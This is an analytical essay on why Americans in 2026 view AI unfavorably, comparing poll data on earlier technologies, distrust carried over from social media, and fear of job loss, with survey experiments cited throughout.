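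The machines did begin to take many factory jobs soon afterward. According to The American Interest, automation hit American industry hard after the recession of 1973–74, and workers in the middle of the pay scale lost ground to those at the top and bottom. On Frey's theory, workers should have revolted against machines then, because technology was replacing them while their incomes fell. Yet there was hardly any debate about automation. Politicians blamed Japan, and later China and Mexico, even though economists had evidence that machines were partly responsible. People's incomes can affect their view of a technology only if they think the technology is to blame.

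The public received the personal computer more favorably. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple as a small company in 1976, and Americans came to associate computers with creativity and independence. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the personal computer created 16 million more American jobs than it destroyed over four decades, most of them outside the technology industry. Marist Poll reports that in 2008, only 16% of full-time workers who used a computer had heard of computers or automation replacing jobs at their own workplace in the previous three years.

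### The internet in the 1990s

By the 1990s very few Americans disliked computers. In Pew Research Center's *1998 Technology Survey* (1998) of 2,000 adults, 61% said they liked "computers and technology", 6% disliked them and 26% had mixed feelings. The answers had been almost the same in 1994 and 1995. The share of adults who went online rose from 14% in June 1995 to 42% in December 1998, while the share who disliked computers and technology rose by two points.

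In 1998, 54% of people worried at least somewhat that computers and technology were being used to invade their privacy, and 28% felt overloaded with information. Most of those who were not online were uninterested rather than hostile, and 57% of them were "not at all" worried about missing out. It was easy to be indifferent then because people could still live and work without the internet.

The best single source is a Pew poll of 1,546 adults from April and May 1999. Pew split the sample in two, read each half a different list of changes, and asked whether each change had been for the better, for the worse or had not made much difference. Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) gives these results:

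| Technology | Better | Worse | Not much difference | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 96% | 1% | 2% | +95 |
| Automobile | 91% | 6% | 3% | +85 |
| Computer | 87% | 8% | 2% | +79 |
| Email | 71% | 9% | 12% | +62 |
| Television | 73% | 21% | 4% | +52 |
| Internet | 69% | 18% | 7% | +51 |
| Cell phones | 66% | 22% | 10% | +44 |
| Nuclear energy | 48% | 30% | 14% | +18 |
| Cloning of sheep | 15% | 49% | 23% | −34 |
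| Nuclear weapons | 19% | 63% | 11% | −44 |

Radio, cars and television were old by 1999, so their scores reflect how people judged them after decades of use. The internet, email and cell phones were still new. Sheep cloning was even newer, as scientists had announced the first cloned sheep, Dolly, only two years earlier.

Younger adults viewed the internet more favorably than older adults did. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reported that 75% of people under 50 called it a change for the better, compared with 51% of those 65 and older. On most questions about AI, however, younger adults are more negative than older adults.

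### How unusual is the reception of AI?

The fairest comparison is between the internet around 1999 and AI in 2026, when between two-fifths and half of adults used each. Two polls from 2000 used questions about the internet similar to those pollsters now ask about AI. The first is part of a long-running study led by Jeffrey Cole of the University of Southern California, whose *Does the Internet make the world a better place?* reports answers to a question about "new communications technologies such as internet, pagers, and cell phones". The second is a Gallup poll of February 2000, and Moore's *Americans Say Internet Makes Their Lives Better* gives the views of the 596 internet users in it. The table sets these polls, and the older questions on jobs and the pace of change, beside recent questions about AI.

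| Subject | Earlier technology | AI in 2026 | Main difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the world or society | Cole, 2000: 65% better, 8% worse, 27% neither | Pew: 16% positive, 40% negative, 44% equal or unsure | Cole asked about effects so far, Pew about the next 20 years |
| Effect on one's own life | Moore, 2000: 72% better, 2% worse, 26% no difference | ABC News: 50% good, 49% bad | Gallup reported users only and had a middle answer |
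| Pace of change | HuffPost, 1968: 55% too fast | Pew: 63% too fast | The 1968 question was about all scientific research |
| Jobs | Government of Canada, 1972: 70% expected unemployment | Quinnipiac University: about 70% expected fewer jobs | Canadians in 1972, few of whom used computers |

Krugman is right about the internet. On the question about society, the balance of opinion was +57 for communications technology in 2000 and −24 for AI in 2026. Differences in wording could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Cole's question offered a neutral answer, as Pew's did, and positive answers still outnumbered negative ones by eight to one. Some of the gap may arise because one question asked about the past and the other about the future, and people can imagine disasters that have not happened. But the 1999 survey and the Gallup poll agree with Cole's result.

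One poll from the 1990s makes the internet look more controversial. HuffPost says that Americans were divided in 1998, and again in 2018, on whether the internet's benefits outweighed its disadvantages. But Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good* (2018) found that 70% of internet users called it mostly good for society and 88% called it mostly good for them personally. The 2018 polls contradict each other unless the wording of the questions made a large difference, since people tend to think of disadvantages when a question mentions them. Wording could have made a large difference in 1998 too.

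Krugman's evidence for "emerging technologies" in general is weaker. He relies on computers and the internet, which turned out well for most people. Sheep cloning was also an emerging technology, and its net score of −34 in 1999 is well within the range of AI's scores in recent polls. Americans have therefore rejected new technologies before. AI is unusual because so many people use it and still dislike it, whereas the public never used sheep cloning.

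Pew's remark about curiosity and skepticism fits the record if it means that people usually have doubts. In the past, majorities thought science was moving too fast or computers would eliminate jobs. The shares who say such things about AI are about as large, or slightly larger. But people used to have a favorable opinion overall despite these doubts, unlike today.

In 2025 Gallup found Americans split between those who saw AI as a routine step in the evolution of technology and those who saw it as a unique threat. Gallup suggested that acceptance might follow as use expanded, because people with more experience of AI were more positive. Over the next year, use expanded, but the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight percentage points.

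Cole thinks the internet began with hope and developed problems later, whereas AI began with fears about jobs and even human survival. In USC Annenberg's *AI has begun with fear*, he recalls that the audience at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Texas, cheered the debut of Twitter in 2007 but booed speakers who praised AI. Polls since 2023 fit his account of AI, though Americans had doubts before ChatGPT too. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found many people unsure whether AI was the wave of the future or the end of civilization.

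### The economy or the type of technology?

Widespread discontent with the country did not produce a backlash against computers in the 1990s. In Pew Research Center surveys, only 24% of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in the country in March 1994, compared with 46% in November 1998 and a higher share earlier that year. If general discontent turned people against technology, liking for computers and technology should have risen over that period, but it went from 65% to 61%. Discontent in 1994 was almost as widespread as it is now. The comparison is a small test, however, because it covers only two dates and satisfaction with the country is broader than economic grievance.

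Few Americans who thought life was getting worse in 1999 blamed technology. In a Pew survey that spring, 30% of Americans said life in the country had become worse since the 1950s. Asked why, 69% of that group gave answers about crime and moral decline, 8% mentioned the economy, and only 1% said there was too much technology.

Pew asked about every item in the 1999 table within the same few weeks of an economic boom, so the state of the economy can't explain why net scores ran from +95 to −44. The technology itself must account for most of the differences, though Frey's two types don't explain them well. Nuclear power stations and cloned sheep replaced few workers, and people seem to have disliked them because they were dangerous or morally troubling. Pew also found that less affluent people were generally less enthusiastic about technological advances. This agrees with Frey, although it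 could also be because they had less chance to use them.

Frey's theory better explains attitudes to work. In 2017, when unemployment was low and hardly anyone had used a chatbot like today's, *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported a Pew survey about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs. According to Benton's summary of the same title, 72% were worried about that future and 33% were enthusiastic, and people could be both. Even in a good economy, most people were worried when asked about a technology that replaces workers.

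The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, also from before ChatGPT, described AI differently and found that more people supported developing it than opposed it. Its survey defined AI and gave each person five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list that included translation and the diagnosis of disease. Most of these uses sound as if they help people do something, although translators might see machine translation as a threat to their jobs. The two surveys asked about different feelings, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Americans welcomed AI as an enabling technology and feared it as a replacing one, even before they had much experience of it.

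In the evidence since the 1990s, people's expectations of what a technology will do predict their attitude toward it better than the state of the economy does. Hard times may still matter when people connect them with the technology, as the Luddites did and American factory workers in the late 1970s mostly did not. It is therefore still possible that Americans expect AI to replace them and that high prices make that prospect more frightening.

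Another possibility is that Americans had already become more hostile to many kinds of technology. Noah Smith, the economics writer whose essay on loving AI appeared in Asia Times, lists recent American movements against mRNA vaccines, electric cars, self-driving cars, smartphones, nuclear power and even wind and solar power. Few of these threaten many people's jobs. In Cole's surveys, the share of Americans who said communications technology makes the world better fell from 65% in 2000 to 41% in 2023. Part of that fall came during the 2008 recession, but another large drop came in 2017 and 2018, when jobs were plentiful. Cole thinks people at that time blamed the internet for misinformation and political division.

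## How much distrust did AI inherit from social media?

Technology companies had lost much of the public's trust before ChatGPT existed, and Krugman thinks this is one reason people dislike AI. He attributes the loss to the harm social media did and to technology products getting worse. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks Americans judge AI by their last twenty years of experience with technology. If they are right, some of the hostility to AI comes from distrust that predates the price rises of 2022 and has little to do with jobs or bills, so economic grievance explains less of it.

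### The techlash

Since 2010, Pew has asked Americans whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 140 January 2024 Final Topline* (2024) gives these results:

| Date | Method | Positive | Negative | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Phone | 68% | 18% | +50 |
| February 2012 | Phone | 70% | 18% | +52 |
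| September–October 2015 | Phone | 71% | 17% | +54 |
| July 2019 | Phone | 50% | 33% | +17 |
| July–August 2019 | Online | 58% | 40% | +18 |
| July 2021 | Online | 52% | 46% | +6 |
| October 2022 | Online | 49% | 47% | +2 |
| January 2024 | Online | 53% | 44% | +9 |

Krugman compares 2015 with 2022, but Pew switched from phone interviews to online surveys in between. On the phone, people could volunteer that the effect was mixed, while the online survey offered only two answers. Pew used both methods in the summer of 2019. The positive shares differed by eight points, but net favorability was almost the same, so net favorability is safer to compare over time. It fell from +54 in 2015 to +2 in 2022, and most of the fall came before 2019.

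Krugman is therefore right that the goodwill had gone by the time ChatGPT was released. But Americans were then evenly divided about technology companies rather than hostile to them. In the same October 2022 survey, 71% said large corporations had a negative effect.

This turn of public and political opinion against large technology companies became known as the techlash. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had used its site to try to influence American politics. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. UPI (2019) linked the fall in Pew's figures to such scandals. But Pew didn't ask the question between 2015 and 2019, so its figures can't show how much any one event mattered.

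Members of both parties grew less positive about the companies over those four years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* (2019) reported that the share with a positive view fell from 72% to 44% among Republicans, with a similar decline among Democrats, to 54%. Republicans complained mainly about censorship. Pew Research Center (2018) found that 85% of them thought social media sites probably censored political views, and 64% thought major technology companies favored liberals. Democrats were generally more concerned about false stories, foreign interference and corporate power. Benton Institute's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* reports that the share of Americans who thought social media companies had too much political power rose from 72% in 2020 to 78% in 2024, and that the increase was largest among Democrats.

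The share of Republicans with a positive view fell from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed (Nadeem, 2024, *Small and large businesses, banks, and technology companies*). Between those surveys, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son, then banned Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

Censorship can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans turned even more sharply against other big companies. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of Republicans with a positive view of banks fell from 63% to 38%, and the share with a positive view of large corporations from 54% to 26%, according to Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022).

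Among Americans as a whole, though, technology companies lost more public confidence than other institutions. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes a panel study of 2,370 people interviewed in 2018 and again in 2021. Average confidence in Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by 13% to 18%, more than for any other institution included in both waves. The researchers had expected confidence to rise, since people depended on Amazon and Google during the pandemic.

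### Distrust since ChatGPT

Concern about AI jumped within eight months of ChatGPT's release, while opinion of technology companies improved slightly, from +2 in October 2022 to +9 in January 2024. Growing distrust of the companies therefore can't have caused the jump, although existing distrust may have made people readier to think badly of ChatGPT when it came out.

Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026) shows that the share of US adults with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, 24% in 2025 and 20% in June 2026. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share with very little confidence or none rose from 32% to 41% in the last year. Average confidence in 14 other institutions was 27% in both 2022 and 2026, so the decline for technology companies over that period was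 not part of a general loss of confidence in institutions.

AI may have caused the latest drop. Opinion of AI worsened in the same year, and by then the largest technology companies were putting AI into most of their products. People may distrust Google because they dislike AI, as well as the other way round. A survey that found both attitudes in the same people today would therefore be poor evidence that AI inherited its unpopularity from social media.

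Democrats now trust technology companies less than Republicans do. In January 2024, 58% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 13% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had confidence in large technology companies. Part of the change came in 2025, when Democrats' confidence fell by double digits, according to Deseret News (2025). The heads of Meta, Amazon and Google had attended Trump's inauguration that January. Republicans had also become less worried about censorship. In *Echelon Insights Attitudes Survey Toplines* (2025), published by TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, 59% of Republican voters thought the industry was friendlier to free speech than five years earlier.

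The size of the reversal is uncertain. Pew and Gallup ask different questions, and Gallup describes a Republican lead in confidence as typical.

Republicans also used to worry about AI more than Democrats did, but now Democrats worry more. The parties' views of AI have thus roughly followed their views of the companies, as one would expect if people's opinion of the companies influences their opinion of AI. But the president's alliance with the industry could have changed both views, in which case party loyalty is a confounder.

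Poorer people do not distrust large technology companies more than richer people do. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 37% of people with household incomes under $50,000 had very little confidence in these companies, compared with 42% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The difference by age was much larger, with 56% of people aged 18 to 34 having very little confidence, compared with 27% of those 55 and older.

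### How social media and AI differ

AI spread faster than social media. In Pew's surveys, about 5% of American adults used a social media site in 2005 and about half did in 2011. Chatbots reached about half of adults a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. People had used social media for a decade before its big scandals, but they heard warnings about AI from the beginning.

Technology companies were popular when social media was new, especially with the young. Pew Research Center (2010) found that 80% of adults under 30 viewed them positively, as did 52% of those 65 and older. The question also covered companies like Apple and Microsoft, so it measures goodwill toward the industry rather than toward Facebook. AI had no such period of popularity after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 62% of respondents were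 concerned about AI and 21% were excited, while 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

The harms people associate with technology in general are mostly those they blame on social media. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026 how concerned they were about technology's effects. These are the shares who were very concerned about each:

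- misinformation: 63%
- personal privacy: 54%
- children's development: 50%
- political polarization: 46%
- corporate power: 42%
- the job market: 30%
- economic inequality: 27%

Jobs matter more when pollsters ask about AI, as the October ABC poll showed. But the older complaints about privacy and children's safety online remain, and in Annenberg's survey people were even more negative about these than about jobs. Americans seem to have added a fear about work to the fears they already had about social media. This is some of the better evidence that AI inherited distrust from social media, but AI also creates its own risks to privacy and children, which could worry people who never distrusted social media.

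Social media caused few visible problems in the places where people live. The main exception was San Francisco, where protesters who blamed technology workers for rising rents blocked the private buses of Google and other companies in 2013 and 2014. Social media companies also ran data centers, but these were rarely a national issue, as they are now with AI. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their neighborhood and 14% said they would support one.

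Social media was free, and the companies made money from advertisements based on users' personal data. Users could resent this without feeling any poorer. AI companies hope to sell software that does paid work, which naturally raises the question of who will get the money. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reported that 49% of registered voters thought Trump's AI policies served a pro-Big Tech agenda, and only 13% thought families or workers benefited most. The pollster, Morning Consult, worked with the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

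### Do the same people dislike both?

YouGov's survey also asked the same people how social media and AI affect society. They rated social media worse, with 26% calling its effect positive and 53% negative, compared with 29% and 44% for AI. They were less negative about the effects on their own lives, where 35% called social media's effect positive and 30% negative, compared with 30% and 26% for AI.

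If AI had simply inherited the dislike of social media, the groups most hostile to social media should also be the most hostile to AI. YouGov's figures for effects on society give the following net favorability:

| Group | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | −27 | −15 |
| Aged 18–29 | −6 | −9 |
| Aged 65 and older | −30 | −14 |
| Democrats | −27 | −20 |
| Republicans | −26 | −6 |
| No college degree | −16 | −14 |
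| College degree | −44 | −14 |
| Family income under $50,000 | −14 | −15 |
| Family income $100,000 or more | −36 | −7 |

The two columns show different patterns. Graduates are far more negative than other people about social media but no more negative about AI. Democrats and Republicans agree about social media but disagree about AI. High earners are much more negative than low earners about social media but, if anything, less negative about AI. That would make sense if people on low incomes expect AI to harm them in a way that social media did not, or if high earners get more out of AI at work. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and some of the groups have only about 500 people, so the eight-point gap between income groups on AI could be due to chance, but the gaps of more than 20 points on social media are too large for that.

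These group averages can hide a link between individuals' views of social media and their views of AI. Among graduates, for example, the people who hate Facebook may be the same ones who hate ChatGPT. YouGov collected the answers needed to check this, but its published tables don't break down views of AI by views of social media.

People also distinguish between companies within the industry. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust in organizations to use AI responsibly, meaning the share of people who trusted them minus the share who did not. Net trust was −23 for social media platforms, −18 for large technology companies and −14 for AI companies. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies that Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll. Distrust of social media evidently doesn't extend to the whole computer industry.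 Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* found that 59% of Americans viewed that industry positively in 2025, a higher share than for almost any other.

The best test would be to ask the same people about technology companies before November 2022 and about AI afterward, but no such study seems to have appeared. The panel that Brookings describes has the early interviews but no published question about AI. In that panel, people who in 2018 expected technology to make life or society worse had less confidence in the companies in 2021 than less pessimistic people who had started at the same level of confidence. General pessimism about technology may therefore come first and lead people to distrust both Facebook and AI.

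Other surveys measured people's trust and their opinion of AI at the same time. *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that Americans who trusted the people and organizations managing AI supported AI more, partly because they saw fewer risks and more benefits. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 adults to test whether trust in AI companies predicted support for slowing AI down. But trusting a company to control AI is so similar to having a good opinion of AI that even a strong link between them would be little evidence of what people thought of Facebook in 2018.

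The evidence supports a weak version of the claim that AI inherited distrust from social media. AI arrived without the goodwill that once protected technology companies, and people already had complaints they could apply to it. There is no good evidence that dislike of social media itself turned people against AI.

### Did dislike of social media have political effects?

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks the history of social media is a reason not to expect much from the backlash against AI. In May 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted his argument under the title *Do Americans really hate AI?* Hall noted that AI ranked only 29th among issues important to Americans in a survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor. Americans have been negative about social media for ten years, he wrote, and "there has been no meaningful political action". There were protests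 against social media too, and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters in 2018.

He is right about the dislike. MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something* reports that 64% of Americans in 2024 thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country and 10% a mostly positive one, and that the negative share had not changed since 2020. But he goes too far about the lack of action, because legislators have passed many laws:

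- Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing users or posts for political reasons.
- Utah passed a law in 2023 requiring parents' consent before minors could open social media accounts.
- Florida passed a law in 2024 that bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15.
- Congress passed a law in 2024 to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.
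- Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI.

Outside the United States, Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms in December 2025.

The American laws had less effect than the list suggests. The industry challenged many of the state laws in court, and judges blocked several, at least for a time. Congress acted on TikTok mainly out of fear of China, and the president then repeatedly delayed enforcement. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a broader bill on children's safety online, but the House did not pass it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had about nine times as much revenue in 2024 as in 2015. Hall has a good case if "meaningful" action means action that made the companies smaller or poorer.

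The laws also show that legislators found it easiest to act on complaints about censorship and harm to children. Republican states targeted censorship, and both parties targeted harm to children, which few people will defend. Complaints about the companies' economic power led to antitrust lawsuits but no major new federal law. With AI, legislators may likewise regulate children's chatbots before they address jobs or the distribution of profits.

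Yet social media is an imperfect precedent, because hardly anyone thought it would take their job or raise their electricity bill. Hall expects a real populist backlash if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI. In Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, he warns in particular about "jobless prosperity", in which many people lose their jobs while the economy booms. His prediction implies that Americans' current dislike of AI is much like their dislike of social media, and that it will become a political force only when people lose their jobs to AI.

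## How much of the hostility is fear of losing work?

The job losses Hall describes have not happened yet, but many Americans fear them. Polls show people worry much more about jobs in general than about their own.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, and 7% thought it would increase it. But among the 800 respondents who had jobs, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all.

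Other polls find a similar gap, though the share of people who fear for their own work varies. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported that 41% of employed citizens were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. This is higher than Quinnipiac's figure, probably because it includes people who feared only a cut in hours. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more.

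Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. The share who worried stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, then reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share was 27%, seven points higher than a year earlier.

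| Worry | Poll | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may make my job obsolete (employed people) | Quinnipiac University | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Technology may make my job obsolete (workers) | Gallup | 15% (2021), 22% (2023), 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| I may lose my job or hours because of AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | | 41% (February–March 2026) |
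| AI will reduce job opportunities (all adults) | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (all adults) | Pew Research Center | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |

Even people's fear for their own job varies with their politics. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about their job or hours, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Democrats are more likely to have degrees and desk jobs, and AI can do more of the tasks in those jobs, so part of this gap may reflect real differences in risk. But the 18-point gap is large, and some Democrats probably say they are worried because they already dislike AI.

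### Why people fear more for other people's jobs

These beliefs don't contradict each other. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, everyone would tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, and nine in ten could still expect to keep theirs. Quinnipiac and Pew asked whether the number of jobs would increase or decrease, but not by how much, so the 70% who expect fewer jobs may expect only a small loss.

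The state of the job market is another reason. Brown and Rothschild (2026) reported in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* that new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s. Employers were laying off few people, but they were also hiring few. Workers put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at 46%, close to the lowest figure the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has recorded. In such a market, people with steady jobs can reasonably feel safe and still worry about relatives who are out of work.

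People may also overestimate their own prospects. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, noted that they seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. They also know their own jobs, including the parts a chatbot can't do, but know other people's jobs mostly from the news. The gap between general and personal worry existed before today's AI. Arntz and Blesse found that a majority of the people they surveyed saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

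### How much hostility these fears could explain

Fear for one's own job can't account for most of AI's unpopularity. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 57% of respondents had jobs and 30% of those feared for them, or about 17% of all adults. In the same poll, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Even if all of the 17% were among that 55%, they would make up less than a third of it. With Annenberg's higher figure, their share would be at most a little over two-fifths.

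This calculation leaves out people who fear for their family's jobs. A retired nurse has no job to lose, but she may dread what AI will do to her granddaughter's career. That would also be a personal concern, and neither poll measured it. Most older people in the Quinnipiac poll thought AI would reduce job opportunities, including 66% of baby boomers and 57% of people born before 1946. The share was highest among people born after 1996, at 81%.

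The claim that hostility to AI comes from fear of losing work therefore depends mainly on concern about jobs across society. That concern is common enough to explain a great deal, but people who like AI share it. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users and non-users were almost equally likely to expect harm to jobs, yet non-users were far more likely to expect AI to be bad for the country. Expecting job losses therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups. It may still matter if people weigh those losses differently, since a heavy user may expect layoffs but think that better medicine or an easier working day outweighs them.

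Americans also distinguish between jobs and growth, as Annenberg's results suggested. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 adults. Net favorability was +10 for the idea that AI would speed up economic growth, but −30.4 for the idea that it would create more jobs. Berkowitz interprets this as a gap between what people expect for the country and for individuals. But both questions were about the country, so the answers more likely show a belief about who will benefit from growth than a personal fear.

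Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports a February 2026 survey that asked 1,741 voters to describe in their own words how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. The most common theme was job loss and economic displacement, but only about one in five of those who answered raised it. The theme included answers about AI replacing workers, automating jobs or concentrating wealth among its owners, so the share who mentioned jobs may be smaller. The next most common themes were misinformation and the loss of human skills.

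Changes over time only partly support the claim that hostility to AI comes from fear of losing work. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share expecting AI to harm their daily lives rose by 11. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education also rose, by 10 points. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, including its effect on jobs.

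Worry about the job market also grew while hostility to AI was falling. According to Brown and Rothschild, the share of Americans telling Pew they were very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 31% in January 2024 to 41% in April 2025. The share telling Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. A bad job market turns people against AI only if they connect the two, and more people may have begun to do that in late 2025. By October 2026, 48% were very concerned about people being unable to find work, and half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

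### What fear of automation does to people's politics

Experiments can test whether fear of losing a job changes a person's views. The largest one discussed here, Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), predates ChatGPT. Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 people in the American labor force to estimate the chance that, within ten years, automation, robots or AI would make them lose their job or stop them from finding one. The average answer was 35%. Among the top tenth of earners, people under 40 put the risk at nearly 50% and older people at less than 30%.

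The researchers then gave half of the respondents an estimate of the risk for people in their occupation. They told some that it came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs. The estimate was actually the average guess of workers in the same occupation in a May 2020 survey, not a forecast based on what machines could do. The researchers used it to change people's beliefs. A cook who saw 45%, for example, got bad news if they had guessed 20% and good news if they had guessed 80%.

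Bad news made people want more help from the government. Those who saw a risk at least 50 points higher than their own guess wanted an average income tax rate about 4 percentage points higher. Their preferred universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, more than doubled (a rise of 77 log points). Bad news also made people more interested in joining a union and less interested in voting, but it didn't make them more willing to retrain or change occupation.

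The effect on preferred tax rates is smaller than the correlation would suggest. Among people who saw no number, those with no fear of automation favored an average tax rate below 15%, while those certain they would lose their jobs favored about 33%. Based on that gap, a 50 to 100 point increase in fear should raise the preferred rate by at least 9 points, more than twice the effect in the experiment. Either people didn't fully believe the number, or much of the correlation comes from other differences between fearful and confident workers.

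Golin and Rauh's results are about taxes and benefits, and a person can want both without disliking AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes an experiment in Spain that is more relevant to hostility, in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. It also cites experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not their policy preferences. So there is little evidence that fear for jobs makes people want to restrain technology, and mixed evidence that it makes them want redistribution.

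Haslberger and colleagues tested how using AI, rather than being told about it, affects people's attitudes. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers expected seeing a machine do office work to make people fear for their jobs and dislike AI.

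People who used ChatGPT were no more likely to think AI would replace them within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to people like them and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Yet they supported government retraining more strongly and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers think users expected to benefit from AI but worried about people who would not.

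The experiment shows that people's opinion of AI can change while their fear for their own job stays the same. The session lasted only about half an hour, so it doesn't show that using AI at work for years is reassuring. ChatGPT was also much weaker in 2023 than AI systems are now. Few participants in either group thought they would lose their job, so there was little fear to reduce. People who had opened an account were probably more curious about AI than average, although 23% of them never used it.

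Golin and Rauh found that raising people's estimate of their own risk of losing work increases support for redistribution, whereas Haslberger and colleagues found that support for government help rose without any change in perceived risk. Both findings can be right, because people may want a stronger safety net for themselves or for others. Neither experiment provides evidence that fear for one's own job is a major cause of hostility to AI.

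*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and likewise concludes that the perceived risk of replacement explains little of people's attitudes to AI. It also warns that experiments asking people to imagine losing their job can produce fears that would not affect their behavior outside the experiment. According to research it cites, workers who feel insecure still tend to blame trade and immigration rather than machines. The paper was written in December 2025, before the latest rise in fear, so workers may have started to blame AI more since then.

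### Workers in the most exposed occupations

In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) found that Western European workers in occupations with high exposure to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, which increasingly favors welfare, and more supportive of the mainstream right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if self-interest led people whose tasks AI can do to want protection from it. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and raise their earnings without much increasing their risk of unemployment, an expectation that would give them less reason to want higher taxes.

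Golin and Rauh measured fear, while Lall measured what AI could do in a person's occupation, so this finding may not contradict theirs. A lawyer may look forward to taking on more clients because AI can draft documents, and a truck driver may fear replacement even though a chatbot can't drive. In both studies, people who expect to lose from AI want more redistribution and people who expect to gain want less. Workers in exposed occupations also tend to be well educated and well paid, so part of the association Lall found could come from their income rather than their hopes for AI.

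Exposed workers seem less confident in the United States, where Gallup found that people in jobs more exposed to AI were more likely to fear displacement. The gap between them and other workers began to widen in early 2026. Exposed workers may have been hopeful until AI became able to do longer tasks on its own, or Americans may be more fearful because they have weaker job protection than most Western Europeans. Workers may also be both hopeful and fearful. A programmer may think AI will raise her salary if she keeps her job but also make her more likely to lose it.

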